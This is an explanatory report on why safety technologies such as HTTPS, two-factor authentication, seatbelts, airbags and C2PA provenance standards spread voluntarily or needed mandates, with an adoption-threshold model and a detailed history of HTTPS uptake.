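# Why some safety technologies spread voluntarily while others needed mandates

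## Five safety technologies and what counts as a mandate

A safety technology is a device, program or technical standard that makes harm less likely or less severe. Some spread to nearly every product of their kind with little help from the law. HTTPS, which encrypts web traffic, is the clearest case. Others, such as the seatbelt, went largely unused until governments passed laws about them. The reasons for this difference matter to makers of AI products, because they or lawmakers are deciding whether those products should put hidden signals in generated images, attach records of origin to files, and include protections that no buyer asked for.

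This report compares HTTPS, two-factor authentication, seatbelts, airbags and provenance standards, which record where a piece of media came from. The first four have had decades to spread, but provenance standards are new, and it is still unclear whether they will be widely adopted.

### How the five technologies work

When a person opens a web page, the request and the reply pass through equipment that strangers run, such as a café's wireless router. Under plain HTTP, whoever controls that equipment can read or change the traffic. HTTPS sends the same traffic through a protocol named Transport Layer Security. According to MDN's *Transport Layer Security (TLS)*, a reference page for web developers, the protocol encrypts the data, reveals any tampering on the way, and lets the server prove that it is the one the visitor wanted. Before a page loads, the browser and server perform a "handshake",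 in which they agree on a set of algorithms, the server presents a certificate to prove its identity, and the two settle on a secret key. The certificate is a file in which an outside organisation has signed the site's public key together with its domain name. Because it only ties a key to a name, a fraudster can hold a valid certificate for a fraudulent site. The site's operator or hosting company has to set up HTTPS.

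Two-factor authentication requires a second proof of identity besides the password. NIST's *Glossary*, the US standards institute's list of terms for digital identity, distinguishes something you know (a password), something you have (a phone or a hardware key) and something you are (a fingerprint). The two proofs must be of different types, so a password plus the name of a first pet does not qualify. The second proof matters because passwords leak, and because criminals collect them through counterfeit login pages, a trick known as phishing. A thief who has only the password still cannot log in. The protection is partial, since a counterfeit page can also collect a code that the user types in. The second proof also adds friction, meaning time, effort or annoyance for the user. Some of this friction is deliberate, as when a device requires a button press at every login so that malware on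 the computer cannot log in unnoticed.

In a crash, an unbelted occupant keeps moving at the car's earlier speed until they hit something hard. A lap and shoulder belt slows the wearer down with the car as its front end crumples, and spreads the force over the pelvis, rib cage and shoulder. According to Kidd's *Seat belts*, a research summary from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, wearing a belt cuts a front-seat occupant's risk of fatal injury by 45% in a car and 60% in an SUV, van or pickup. Belts also protect other people in the car. In a frontal crash, an unbelted passenger sitting behind a belted driver raises the driver's risk of death by 137%, compared with a belted passenger in the same seat.

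Airbags work without any action by the occupant. Sensors measure the severity of an impact and, above a certain threshold, signal inflators to fill the bag with gas in a fraction of a second. According to Mueller's *Airbags*, a companion summary from IIHS, newer systems also check whether the person is wearing a belt. The front bag typically inflates in a crash equivalent to hitting a rigid wall at 10 to 12 mph if the occupant is unbelted, and at about 16 mph if the occupant is belted, because the belt is probably enough up to that speed. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety agency, calls airbags "supplemental restraints" in its advice to car buyers because they work best together with belts.

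Provenance standards address deception rather than injury or theft. The main one comes from an industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), and records that follow it are called Content Credentials. A camera, editing program or AI image generator that supports the standard writes a record of when and with what tool someone made a file, what edits followed, and whether AI was involved. It then computes a hash, a short string of characters that changes if anything in the file changes, and signs the whole record cryptographically. The record usually travels inside the file. When someone opens the file in a program that supports the standard, the program recomputes the hash, checks the signature against a list of trusted signers, and shows a badge or icon.

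Anyone can strip the record out of a file, so C2PA also provides for a watermark, a hidden signal in the content itself that leads a checking program to a stored copy of the record. The record covers only origin and history, so a staged photograph can have flawless credentials. Adding credentials is optional, and C2PA begins its answer with "Maybe" when asked whether people should distrust files that lack them.

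### Installation and use

A safety technology is installed if it is present in a product, but it is in use only if it is working when someone needs it. Injury researchers have long distinguished installation from use. *A life course approach to injury prevention* reproduces a scheme by William Haddon, a founder of the field, which sorts the causes of harm by whether they lie with the person, the vehicle or the surroundings. For the moment of a car crash, the scheme lists "seatbelt use" under the person and the presence of seatbelts and airbags under the vehicle.

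| Technology | Who must install it | Who must act each time | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| HTTPS | The site's operator or its hosting company | Nobody | Visitors, and the site itself |
| Two-factor authentication | The service, and then the user, who has to enrol | The user, when logging in | The account holder, the service, and anyone a thief could reach through the account |
| Seatbelts | The carmaker | Every occupant, on every trip | The wearer and the other people in the car |
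| Airbags | The carmaker | Nobody | The car's occupants |
| Provenance standards | Makers of cameras, editing software and AI tools, plus the platforms and apps that display files | The viewer, who has to notice the record and read it | Viewers and honest publishers |

Installing an airbag is almost the same as using it, and this is nearly true of HTTPS. The small exception is when a visitor types an old-style http:// address, because the first request is then unencrypted and an attacker can block the switch to HTTPS. Browser makers have reduced this risk with a built-in list of sites that the browser always opens over HTTPS.

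The gap is wide for seatbelts, and it is dangerous because belts protect people better than airbags do. Mueller cites NHTSA estimates that, in frontal crashes, a lap and shoulder belt alone cuts the risk of death by 50%, an airbag alone by 34%, and the two together by 61%. Engineers have tried to close the gap with hardware such as interlocks, which limit what the car can do until the people in front buckle up. Kidd reports that drivers in an IIHS study easily got around interlocks by sitting on the belt or fastening it behind their backs.

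The two newer technologies can also be adopted without being fully used. A service can offer two-factor authentication to every customer, yet few may enrol. Content Credentials depend on several programs working together. A camera may sign a photograph, but an editing program may fail to record a crop, a website may discard the record on upload, or the viewer may never click on the icon. A company that "supports" Content Credentials may have handled only one of these steps, and press releases announcing "adoption" seldom specify which.

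### From free choice to legal duty

There are several steps between a voluntary technology and a mandated one, and a single feature can move from one step to the next. Apple's Stolen Device Protection, for example, puts extra checks on certain actions when an iPhone is away from places its owner often visits. Apple launched it in early 2024 as an optional feature. 9to5Mac's *iOS 26.4 will automatically turn on strict security feature for all iPhones* notes that the added restrictions might have been inconvenient for the average person. In 2026, with iOS 26.4, Apple turned the feature on by default for ordinary iPhones. Business devices followed one small update later, according to 9to5Mac's *Stolen Device Protection now enabled by default for enterprise devices*. Owners can still switch it off, but those who never open the settings menu now have the protection.

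A condition set by a gatekeeper goes further. A gatekeeper is a firm that can set terms for others because most users go through its product, as Google can with its Chrome browser. In October 2025, *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) announced that from Chrome 154, due a year later, the browser would ask for the user's permission before a first visit to any public site without HTTPS. This changes a default for users, but it also makes owners of unencrypted sites choose between moving to HTTPS and having Chrome warn their visitors. Infosecurity Magazine's headline, *Chrome to Make HTTPS Mandatory by Default in 2026*, called the change mandatory, although no law required it and no authority would fine sites that didn't comply.

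Next is the industry pledge, such as the one twenty carmakers made in 2016 to make automatic emergency braking, which applies the brakes when a collision is imminent, standard on nearly all new cars sold in the United States. A pledge relies on reputation and on rivals watching each other. The UK government's *Using behavioural insights in developing alternatives to regulation* concludes that peer pressure is likely to bring firms in where an industry is small, fairly uniform and closely connected. Carmakers fit that description, but the owners of the world's websites do not.

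The last two steps are legal duties, one on makers and the other on users. Front airbags are an example of a duty on makers. In the US Code of Federal Regulations, *Standard No. 208; Occupant crash protection* requires carmakers to protect people in the front seats "by means that require no action by vehicle occupants", and for newer cars it specifies an airbag as the means. The rule places no duty on the driver. Laws that require people to wear seatbelts are an example of a duty on users. According to NHTSA, New York passed the first such state law in 1984. By then, new American cars had come with belts for two decades.

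A seatbelt warning falls between these two duties. The carmaker must install the light and chime, but their purpose is to get the occupant to buckle up. A recent US Department of Transportation rule extends the requirement to rear seats.

Policy scholars have built similar scales. *Public health ethical issues*, a 2007 report by Britain's Nuffield Council on Bioethics, ranks government actions on an "intervention ladder" that runs from doing nothing, through information, changed defaults and taxes, to rules that remove choices. Its example of a changed default is a restaurant that serves a healthier side dish as standard and chips on request. The higher the rung, the stronger the justification a government needs. The ladder was designed for governments, so it has no rung for a browser maker that changes what website owners do without consulting any government.

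### Where the line falls

A mandate is a legal duty, with a penalty, to install, switch on or use a technology. By this definition, only the two legal steps are mandates. The other steps count as voluntary uptake, meaning adoption that no law requires of the adopter, even under strong commercial pressure.

This report does not count a condition set by a gatekeeper, such as a browser maker, as a mandate. An online shop that loses customers to a browser warning may feel more compelled than a driver who faces a small, seldom enforced fine. But a gatekeeper's condition needs no legislature, can change with the next software release, and reaches only those who depend on the gatekeeper. A comparison of these histories should test whether such a condition could have achieved what a law did, and calling both mandates would make that harder to see.

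Side airbags are hard to classify as mandated or voluntary. US law sets a level of protection in side crashes without naming side airbags, but carmakers usually reach it by fitting them. King, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *The spectrum of regulatory models and its application to the digital economy*, a working paper for the OECD, class rules of this sort as performance-based regulation, one step away from command-and-control. Crash ratings also encouraged carmakers to fit them. Since IIHS began rating cars for side crashes in 2003, every vehicle with a good rating has had side airbags that protect the head. Side airbags are therefore in effect mandated, but they are weak evidence of what the mandate achieved by itself.

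Provenance metadata could also become a way to comply with a law that doesn't specifically require it. C2PA describes its standard as opt-in, but one of its scenarios is a law that makes advertisers disclose retouched bodies, with Content Credentials as an easy way to comply. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act similarly requires providers to mark AI-generated content so that machines can detect it, but allows more than one technique.

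A mandate can also bind a small group. CIS's *White House Announces Federal Websites Must Move to HTTPS* describes a 2015 White House order requiring federal agencies to move their public websites to HTTPS. The order didn't apply to the rest of the web, where adopting HTTPS remained voluntary.

The regulation scholar John Braithwaite argues in *Responsive regulation* that firms cooperate with mild enforcement partly because they can see that the regulator is able to escalate. If so, some voluntary uptake depends on the threat of a law, and a pledge made while a regulator was drafting a rule is poor evidence that industry would have acted on its own.

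The order in which governments act also skews any comparison. Wilton Park's *Focus on 'why'*, a note for a March 2026 meeting on cybersecurity rules, describes regulation as a last resort after incentives, voluntary codes and technical standards have failed. Governments do not always wait that long, but to the extent that they do, the mandated technologies were harder to spread from the start, and their slow uptake before the laws reflects that difficulty as much as the weakness of voluntary methods.

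## Why a useful safety technology may not spread by itself

A safety technology that works may still not spread voluntarily. In the standard economic account, people will buy something without prompting if it is worth more to them than it costs. Viscusi and Gayer's *Behavioral Public Choice* starts from this account, in which voluntary trade under ideal conditions produces an efficient result without government help. Markets for safety technologies often don't meet those conditions. The buyer may not be the person who benefits, may be unable to see the benefit, may tire of the effort, or may gain little until many others adopt the technology.

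### Paying for other people's safety

*Economics of Networks*, a set of MIT lecture slides by Sadler, defines an externality as a side effect that market prices do not reflect. Pollution is the usual example, since a refinery pays for its oil but not for the air it pollutes. An externality can also be a benefit, which goes to people other than the one who pays for the technology or puts up with it.

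LoJack, a hidden transmitter that helps police find a stolen car, is a clear example of a safety technology that mostly benefits people who did not buy it. NBER's *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* explains that the device does not make its owner's car any less likely to be stolen. But thieves cannot tell which cars have one, so every car in the area becomes riskier to steal. Car theft in Boston fell by 50% after LoJack arrived, though other causes may have contributed. In *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*, Ayres and Levitt (1997) estimated that in high-crime areas one more device brought society benefits worth up to 15 times its cost, while buyers received less than a tenth of the total benefit. An owner who receives a tenth of the benefit has reason to buy only if the total is more than ten times the price. Ayres and Levitt concluded that the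 market supplied too few of the devices and that the insurance discounts of the time were far too small to correct this.

In computer security, one party often guards a system while another suffers when it fails. Anderson and Moore (2006), in *The Economics of Information Security*, argue that bad incentives cause security failures at least as often as bad design does. With cash machines, for example, American banks generally had to refund a disputed withdrawal unless they could show that the customer was cheating. British banks mostly got away with insisting that their machines were secure, so the customer had to be mistaken or lying. Yet the British banks spent more on security and suffered more fraud. Anderson and Moore attribute this to bank staff becoming careless because they knew nobody would take complaints seriously. The two countries' banks differ in many ways, so the comparison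 is suggestive at best, but it implies that liability affects how well a firm spends its security budget as well as how much it spends.

Consumers also have little reason to pay for protection that mainly benefits others. Around 2000, a typical virus used the infected computer to attack some company's website. The economist Hal Varian observed, as Anderson and Moore report, that a person might pay $20 to stop a virus from wiping their own hard disk, but not to stop it from attacking Microsoft. People and companies may also skip precautions when those taken by others already protect them. Parents may leave a child unvaccinated because the neighbours' children are immune, and an airline may not screen bags that come from a carrier it considers careful.

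### Benefits that buyers cannot see

A buyer who would receive the whole benefit of a safety technology may still refuse to pay for it if good and bad products look alike. George Akerlof's example is a town with 50 good used cars, worth $2,000 each, and 50 bad ones, worth $1,000 each. Only the sellers know which are which. Buyers might offer the average, $1,500, but at that price nobody with a good car will sell, and the price falls towards $1,000. Anderson and Moore apply this to software. Buyers have no reason to trust a vendor's claims about security, and often the vendor doesn't know how secure the program is either, so a vendor earns nothing extra for taking more care. A company still competing for market share has another reason to postpone security, because security can make work harder for the outside developers it needs to attract.

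Car safety has a similar problem, because a crash that did no harm is easy to overlook. *Auto Safety Regulation* (Arnould and Grabowski, 1981) examined two possible market failures behind low seatbelt use, poor information and external effects. Fewer than 20% of people in American cars wore belts at the time.

### Small risks and daily effort

Better information might not change people's behavior much if the risk is small and the precaution takes repeated effort. Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, argues that people who ignore security advice are behaving rationally. Suppose an attack hits 1% of users each year and each victim spends ten hours cleaning up. Averaged over all users, the loss is 0.98 seconds per person per day. Advice that takes longer than that to follow each day takes more time than it saves, even if it prevents every attack.

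Herley then uses real figures for phishing. He takes an estimate that 0.37% of users fell victim each year and again assumes that each victim lost ten hours, which gives an expected loss of 2.22 minutes per user per year. Checking web addresses for a minute a day would take 365 minutes a year, 164 times as long. Phishing cost Americans about $60 million a year, or 33 cents for each adult online, and banks usually refunded the losses. At twice the minimum wage, an hour of every American user's time was worth $2.6 billion.

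Herley argues that bad advice keeps coming because experts describe the worst case while users respond to the average one. At a victim rate of 0.37%, the worst case is about 270 times as bad as the average. Old rules also pile up, because whoever retires one gets no credit and may be blamed. Herley accepts that most of the advice brings some benefit, but disputes that the benefit is worth the effort.

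The 0.37% in this calculation comes from a population in which some people were already careful, and phishing would be more profitable if nobody were. The calculation also leaves out much of what a thief can do to other people with a stolen account. Still, the argument about repeated effort holds up well, and it also applies to cars. The Office of Technology Assessment (1982) noted in *Mandatory Passive Restraint Systems in Automobiles*, a background paper for the US Congress, that people drive for hundreds of hours a year, so an analyst could ignore the discomfort of a belt only if it were extraordinarily low per hour. By the same reasoning, a protection that takes two minutes to set up and then runs unattended has a much better chance of spreading voluntarily than one that takes two seconds a day.

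### A simple model of adoption

Some technologies are worth little to the first person who adopts them. Ozment and Schechter (2006), in *Bootstrapping the Adoption of Internet Security Protocols*, call this a bootstrapping problem: nobody adopts, although a whole group would gain if its members all did. A reduced version of their model, with straight-line network gains instead of diminishing ones, also has room for the other obstacles. A party adopts when

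B + N·x + P > C

Here B is the benefit the party expects for itself regardless of what others do, and x is the share of parties that have already adopted. N is the extra gain if everyone else adopts, P is the pressure from a gatekeeper, liability or law, and C is the cost, including friction. All of these are in the same units, such as dollars per year. Setting the two sides equal gives the critical mass, the share beyond which others gain by joining without further pressure:

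x* = (C − B − P) / N

The numbers in this table are invented.

| Case | B | N | P | C | Critical mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2 | 20 | 0 | 10 | 40% |
| Cheaper or easier to use | 2 | 20 | 0 | 4 | 10% |
| Strong pressure | 2 | 20 | 8 | 10 | 0% |
| No dependence on others | 2 | 0 | 0 | 10 | None exists |

With the starting values, adoption costs each party 10, and its benefit rises from 2 for the first adopter to 22 when everyone has adopted. A newcomer stays out at 39% adoption, where the benefit is 9.8, but joins at 41%, where it is 10.2. Above the 40% threshold, each new adopter makes joining more attractive to the rest. Everyone would gain from full adoption, but nobody goes first because the first adopter's benefit is 8 less than the cost. Cutting the cost to 4 lowers the threshold to 10%, which a few enthusiasts might reach by themselves. Pressure worth 8 would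 let even the first adopter break even at the original cost.

In these cases pressure can be temporary, because adoption will continue once a gatekeeper or government has pushed uptake past 40%. The last row has no tipping point. The share x drops out of the inequality, so a party adopts only if B + P exceeds C, and with these numbers P has to stay above 8 permanently. If P falls below 8, new buyers won't adopt, and anyone who has to make an effort at each use can stop the next day. If a seat belt law were repealed, for example, the belts already installed in cars would remain, but people might stop wearing them.

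The inequality leaves out external benefits. Suppose each adoption also saves strangers 30. The first adoption would then produce a total benefit of 32 at a cost of 10, but the first potential adopter would still decline because its own benefit is only 2. Part of the network gain is also external, because each new adopter makes the technology more valuable to earlier adopters and receives nothing from them in return.

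Real parties differ, which affects how adoption starts and where it stops. Suppose a fifth of them have a B of 12 and adopt immediately. The others now gain 2 + 4 = 6, still less than 10, so adoption stops at 20%. Ozment and Schechter describe a similar pattern for HTTPS in 2006. Credit card companies had made online merchants use it, but there were fewer than 300,000 website certificates, compared with 40 million registered .com names.

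### Getting past the tipping point

Technologies that prove where a message came from have an additional problem, which is that a missing proof may only mean the sender hasn't adopted them. In Ozment and Schechter's example, Bob receives an unsigned email that appears to come from Alice. If Alice signs all her email, it is a forgery, but if she has never adopted signatures, it may be genuine. Unless Bob knows whether she signs her email, he must either accept unsigned mail and lose most of the benefit of signatures, or reject it and miss genuine mail from everyone who hasn't adopted them. Content Credentials have the same problem with photographs that carry no record.

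Ozment and Schechter list six remedies, each of which changes a particular part of the inequality. A universal mandate raises P for every party, and a partial mandate raises it for enough parties to push x past the critical mass. Bundling the technology with something early adopters want raises B, and a subsidy lowers C. Organisers can also persuade a group to adopt together, or designers can aim for a technology that is worth adopting within a single organisation. Fax machines spread in this last way, because companies first bought them to connect their own offices.

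SSH, a program for controlling a distant computer over an encrypted connection, is the best security example of a technology that spread voluntarily. Rosasco and Larochelle, in *Lessons from the Success of SSH*, found that it replaced telnet, an insecure predecessor, because it did the same job and was easier to use. They also found that needing other people to adopt it too hardly slowed its spread. Anderson and Moore put IPsec, which encrypts internet traffic at a lower level, in the same category. Ozment and Schechter are more doubtful about IPsec, arguing that companies used it for their private networks but that this did nothing to spread it elsewhere.

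Ozment and Schechter also expected a partial mandate for US agencies, bundling and subsidised software to be enough to spread DNSSEC among those who would benefit from it. They were unsure only how long this would take. DNSSEC signs entries in the internet's address system so that computers can detect forged ones. Twenty years later, it is still far from universal. One reason may be that early adopters faced greater drawbacks than the model assumed. Lian, Rescorla and colleagues (2013), in *Measuring the Practical Impact of DNSSEC Deployment*, explain that an administrator who signs a site's entries protects visitors whose software checks signatures but cuts off visitors with faulty software. Secure versions of the protocol that routes traffic between networks also stalled. Chan, Dash and colleagues (2006), in *Modeling Adoptability of Secure BGP Protocols*, simulated internet providers'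 decisions to find out which designs were more likely to be adopted. Ozment and Schechter's model is good for identifying which changes would help, but their forecast suggests that it is much harder to know in advance whether those changes will be enough.

### The case against mandates

A mandate with a large enough penalty can spread a technology even when its total benefit, including the benefit to strangers, is less than its cost. Haight and Thieme (2013), in *Regulating Automobiles*, a working paper from the market-oriented Mercatus Center, argue that this happens often and that buyers pay for at least part of it. Their most striking example is a US workplace rule on hazardous energy, which Viscusi and Gayer estimate cost more than $100 million per life saved. Haight and Thieme also argue that firms reduce many risks without being required to, because injuries bring lawsuits, bad publicity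 and demands for higher pay. They infer that a rule adds costs only where the extra safety isn't worth the money. That inference holds only if the people deciding receive all the benefits and understand them. LoJack is a counterexample, since car owners went without it even where its benefits would have been many times its cost.

Mandates can also favour the wrong design. Haight and Thieme cite research finding that fuel-economy rules led carmakers to build lighter cars, which increased deaths and injuries in crashes. In the early 1980s, regulators were considering airbags and automatically fastening belts as ways to protect people who did nothing to protect themselves. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, Arnould and Grabowski estimated that airbags would bring slightly larger benefits but cost so much more that automatic belts were the better choice. By those estimates, a rule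 requiring airbags would have favoured the less cost-effective design.

A further objection is that protected people take more risks. Economists call this offsetting behaviour, an idea that goes back to Sam Peltzman's work in 1975. *New Safety Technologies and Vehicle Safety* (Hoy, Huang and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes devices that reduce the damage in a crash, such as airbags, from those that make a crash less likely, such as better brakes. In its model, a driver with an airbag has less to lose and takes less care, which endangers other people, so the logical policy is to tax the device rather than subsidise it. Better brakes can help or harm others, depending on how much less careful the driver becomes. The model does not show how large these effects are. Comparing the accident records of buyers and non-buyers is not enough to measure them either, because careful drivers may be more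 likely to choose the safer car.

Sometimes the market would have supplied the technology without a mandate. Mannering and Winston (1995), in *Automobile Air Bags in the 1990s*, concluded that carmakers offered airbags because buyers were willing to pay for them, and became more willing as they heard about actual crashes from the media and friends. But carmakers were also under federal pressure to provide automatic protection at the time, so buyer demand may not have been their only reason.

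The hardest disagreement is over people who misjudge their own interests. Hunt Allcott and Cass Sunstein think regulators may count the costs of such mistakes, which they call internalities. Law & Liberty's *Can Behavioral Economics Justify the Unbound Regulator?* quotes their description of these as "externalities that individuals impose on themselves". The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Point/Counterpoint* (2015) summarises an exchange in which Brian Mannix and Susan Dudley disagree, warning against letting regulators control consumers for their own good. Viscusi and Gayer add that regulators have biases of their own. For a technology that mainly protects its user, much of the case for a mandate depends on this dispute. If strangers benefit, a government can justify the mandate without claiming to know the user's interests better than the user does.

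### Six factors to test

The obstacles and remedies suggest six factors that should separate the technologies that spread voluntarily from those that needed a law.

| Factor | Place in the model | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Who benefits | How much of the total benefit counts towards B | The more of the benefit goes to outsiders, the lower the uptake without pressure |
| Dependence on others | N | Where N is large, a slow start and then rapid spread, even after pressure ends; where it is near zero, uptake that lasts only as long as the pressure |
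| Gatekeepers | P, from a private firm | Near-universal uptake without a law where a few firms can set terms for everyone else |
| Friction | C, at every use | Installation runs ahead of use, and use jumps when a default or automation removes the effort |
| Visibility of the benefit | B, as the buyer perceives it | Demand rises after ratings or publicity, although the technology has not changed |
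| Threat of liability or law | P, from courts or government | Uptake rises before a law takes effect and slows if the threat fades |

These factors overlap. A browser warning, for example, pressures a website's owner and also shows visitors that something is missing. Five technologies are too few to separate six factors statistically, so timing within each history is better evidence. If uptake rose soon after one factor changed while the others did not, that factor probably mattered. A technology that mostly protected strangers and still spread without a gatekeeper, rating or legal threat would be strong evidence against the model.

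## How browser makers and free certificates spread HTTPS

HTTPS became nearly universal without a law that applied to most websites. Netscape, a browser company, introduced it in the mid-1990s, yet twenty years later most pages still loaded without encryption. All the major browsers had supported HTTPS for years, but website owners also had to adopt it, and for most of them it made sense not to.

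### Why owners left their sites unencrypted

In 2015 the five largest certificate sellers charged an average of $178 a year to cover one domain name and $766 to cover its subdomains as well. These figures come from *Let's Encrypt*, a 2019 paper by Aas, Barnes and colleagues, who built the free alternative.

Setting up HTTPS also took work. The owner had to generate a key with obscure commands, prove control of the domain, sometimes wait days for the certificate, and then change the server's settings. Usability studies found that installation alone often took administrators more than an hour, and they had to repeat the job every year or so. In 2013 only 45% of the certificates on HTTPS servers were correctly configured, and about a fifth of trusted certificates lapsed before the owner renewed them.

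Helme points out in *The encrypted web is coming* that many hosting companies sold HTTPS as a "premium" extra, so site owners who rented space from them often had to pay again. Advertising also held sites back. Browsers warn about or block unencrypted material inside an encrypted page, so a site that depended on advertising could not easily switch until its ad suppliers did.

Website owners gained little from adopting HTTPS, which mainly protects visitors. Few visitors asked for it, because browsers showed a padlock on encrypted pages but no warning on unencrypted ones. Aertsen's master's thesis, *How to bring HTTPS to the masses* (2016), attributes the slow adoption to technical complexity and "adverse economic incentives."

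Payment pages were the exception. The card companies' joint security standard, first issued in 2004, requires merchants to encrypt card numbers that cross public networks. The standard is enforced mostly through contracts rather than law. Banks that handle card payments write it into their agreements with merchants, and can pass on fines or stop processing a merchant's payments. The card companies were therefore gatekeepers for online shops long before browser makers became gatekeepers for the whole web. But their rules protected only card data, so a shop could encrypt its checkout and leave every other page unencrypted.

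### Scares and incentives, 2010 to 2015

Many services encrypted the login page and then went back to plain HTTP. After login, the browser identified the user by sending a cookie, a short piece of text, unencrypted with every request. In October 2010 the programmer Eric Butler released Firesheep, a free browser add-on that collected the cookies of people on the same open Wi-Fi network and let its user open their accounts with a double click. Security engineers had known about the weakness for years, but Firesheep let people without technical skill exploit it. Gmail had already switched to HTTPS by default that January. Facebook and Twitter offered it as a setting in early 2011, and Twitter made it the default in 2012. Owners of sites without accounts had much less reason to worry about Firesheep.

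Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance, from June 2013, gave websites a reason to encrypt ordinary pages as well. That October, newspapers reported that the National Security Agency was collecting data as it passed between Google's and Yahoo's own data centres. In 2014 the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, declared mass monitoring an attack that its protocols should resist. *Measuring HTTPS Adoption on the Web*, a 2017 study by Felt, Barnes and other engineers at Google, Mozilla and Cisco, traces the industry's joint campaign for HTTPS to publicity about surveillance and tampering. Some of the tampering was commercial, such as internet providers inserting their own advertisements into pages.

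Google then gave site owners a direct incentive to encrypt. In August 2014 it began to favour encrypted sites in its search results, though it called this only "a very lightweight signal" and said it affected fewer than 1% of searches. Speed was another incentive. HTTP/2, a faster version of the web's basic protocol, became a standard in May 2015. The standard allows unencrypted connections, but Chrome and Firefox supported it only over encrypted ones. Browser makers restricted other features in the same way. In April 2016, for example, Chrome stopped giving unencrypted pages a visitor's location. These were cases of bundling, one of the six remedies on Ozment and Schechter's list.

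### How automatic certificates work

Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certificate issuer, opened to the public in December 2015. Engineers from Mozilla, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the University of Michigan had worked on it since 2012. It replaced the manual purchase with an exchange between two programs:

1. A program on the web server creates a pair of keys and registers the public one with Let's Encrypt, which uses it as an account.
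2. The program sends an order listing the domain names it wants the certificate to cover.
3. Let's Encrypt replies with a random string of characters.
4. The program places a file containing that string at an agreed address on the site.
5. Let's Encrypt fetches the file. If the string matches, the program has shown that it controls the site.
6. The program sends the site's public key, and Let's Encrypt signs it together with the domain name and returns the certificate.
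7. The program installs the certificate and requests a new one before the old one expires after 90 days.

Let's Encrypt's free, automated certificates removed the fee and most of the labour for website owners. Aas and colleagues argue that each saving depended on the other. A charity could not issue hundreds of millions of free certificates if employees had to check each one, and automation is much less useful if a renewal can fail because a credit card has expired. Let's Encrypt had issued 538 million certificates by January 2019, and its 2018 budget was about $3 million. Corporate sponsors supplied 83% of that year's funding, so technology companies were partly subsidising website owners.

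Let's Encrypt also avoided having to wait for a critical mass of browsers to trust it. Gaining that trust can take years, and a new issuer's certificates are useless until then, so Let's Encrypt arranged for IdenTrust, an established issuer, to vouch for it. Its certificates worked in nearly every browser from the start.

Many site owners did not set up HTTPS themselves. Before 2015, small sites often used web hosts that offered no way to turn on HTTPS, or that told customers to supply their own certificate. By 2019, about 200 hosts had built Let's Encrypt into their services, and some turned on encryption by default for every customer. About half of the domains with a Let's Encrypt certificate got it through a single plugin for cPanel, a control panel that hosts provide to their customers.

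### From padlocks to warnings

In January 2017 Chrome began displaying "Not secure" in the address bar of unencrypted pages that asked for a password or card number. That October Google extended the label to any unencrypted page where the visitor typed something, and in July 2018 to all unencrypted pages.

Labelling unencrypted pages reversed the old signal, which had marked only the encrypted ones. It also made visitors less likely to mistake the padlock for a sign that a site was honest. Google could not have started by labelling every unencrypted page in 2014, because users would have seen the warning on most pages and learned to ignore it. As more sites adopted HTTPS, stronger warnings became practical, and these gave the remaining site owners another reason to switch.

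### Measuring the change

Google's *Transparency Report* tracks the share of pages that Chrome users open over HTTPS, using data from users who opt in. A few very large sites dominate this share because it is weighted by visits. In November 2016, Google (2016) reported that desktop users loaded more than half of their pages over HTTPS and spent two-thirds of their time on such pages.

Felt and colleagues give an example of how browsing habits affect the percentage of page loads that are encrypted. Alice and Bob each search on Google, which is encrypted, and read the same nine unencrypted results. Alice opens each result in a new tab, so one of her ten page loads is encrypted, or 10%. Bob uses the back button between results, reloading Google each time, so his figure is 50%. The study therefore also measured time spent on pages, scanned lists of websites, and examined traffic on a network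 link.

| What the figure counts | Earlier | Later | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pages opened in Chrome, range across operating systems | 30–45% (2015) | 95–99% (about 2020) | Thompson and colleagues |
| 100 top sites, excluding Google's own, that use HTTPS by default | 24% (February 2016) | 44% (February 2017) | Felt and colleagues |
| About a million active sites that offer HTTPS at all | 30% (April 2016) | 40% (February 2017) | Felt and colleagues |
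| The same million sites, HTTPS by default | 5% (April 2016) | 10% (February 2017) | Felt and colleagues |
| Web traffic on one Japanese network link | About 20% (January 2014) | About 40% (January 2017) | Felt and colleagues |

In early 2017, the typical desktop user already did most of their browsing over HTTPS, but nine in ten of the million sites still did not use it by default. Aas and colleagues, using Google's figures, put encrypted page loads at 72% to 95% in 2019, about double the share when Let's Encrypt started. ISRG, the non-profit behind Let's Encrypt, reported that the worldwide share rose from 39% to over 80% in the same four years (ISRG, 2019).

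### Cost, warnings and ranking

Several of these changes overlapped, so the growth curve alone cannot show which of them mattered. Comparing kinds of site helps more.

The largest sites could always afford certificates, and none of the 100 most popular used Let's Encrypt until 2019, so free certificates explain almost none of their switch to HTTPS. Browser warnings may explain part of it. In October 2017, Neowin's *More Chrome traffic is encrypted than ever before* reported that 71 of the top 100 sites used HTTPS by default, up from 37 a year earlier. Together with figures from Felt and colleagues, this means the number rose by 20 in the year to February 2017 and by another 27 in the next eight months, roughly twice the monthly pace. The increase sped up just after the first warnings, but large sites take a long time to convert, and some must have begun before the warnings appeared. Felt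 and colleagues credit public demand and the features that browsers reserved for encrypted pages.

For small sites, cost and defaults mattered more. Mirian, Thompson and colleagues (2018), in *HTTPS Adoption in the Longtail*, scanned a million sites in August 2017 and signed up with the main hosting companies as ordinary customers. Outside the 10,000 most popular sites, 45% supported HTTPS. Among the small sites that used Cloudflare, which turned on a free certificate automatically, 81% did, compared with 24% at GoDaddy, which charged extra for HTTPS on several plans, and 25% among sites that ran their own servers. All of these sites faced the same Chrome warnings and Google ranking rule, so neither can explain gaps this wide.

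Owners who care about security may choose Cloudflare for that reason, which weakens the comparison. But another finding supports the same conclusion. Let's Encrypt's free installation tool worked with only some server software, yet sites on supported software were hardly more likely to use HTTPS. A free tool that owners had to find and run seems to have done much less to spread HTTPS than a host that set it up for them.

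Counts of Let's Encrypt's certificates also overstate how much it spread HTTPS among established sites. Most of its users were new to HTTPS, but three-quarters of those among the more popular sites that had stayed in the top million since 2015 had previously held a certificate from another issuer. Many of these sites' owners were saving money rather than adopting HTTPS for the first time.

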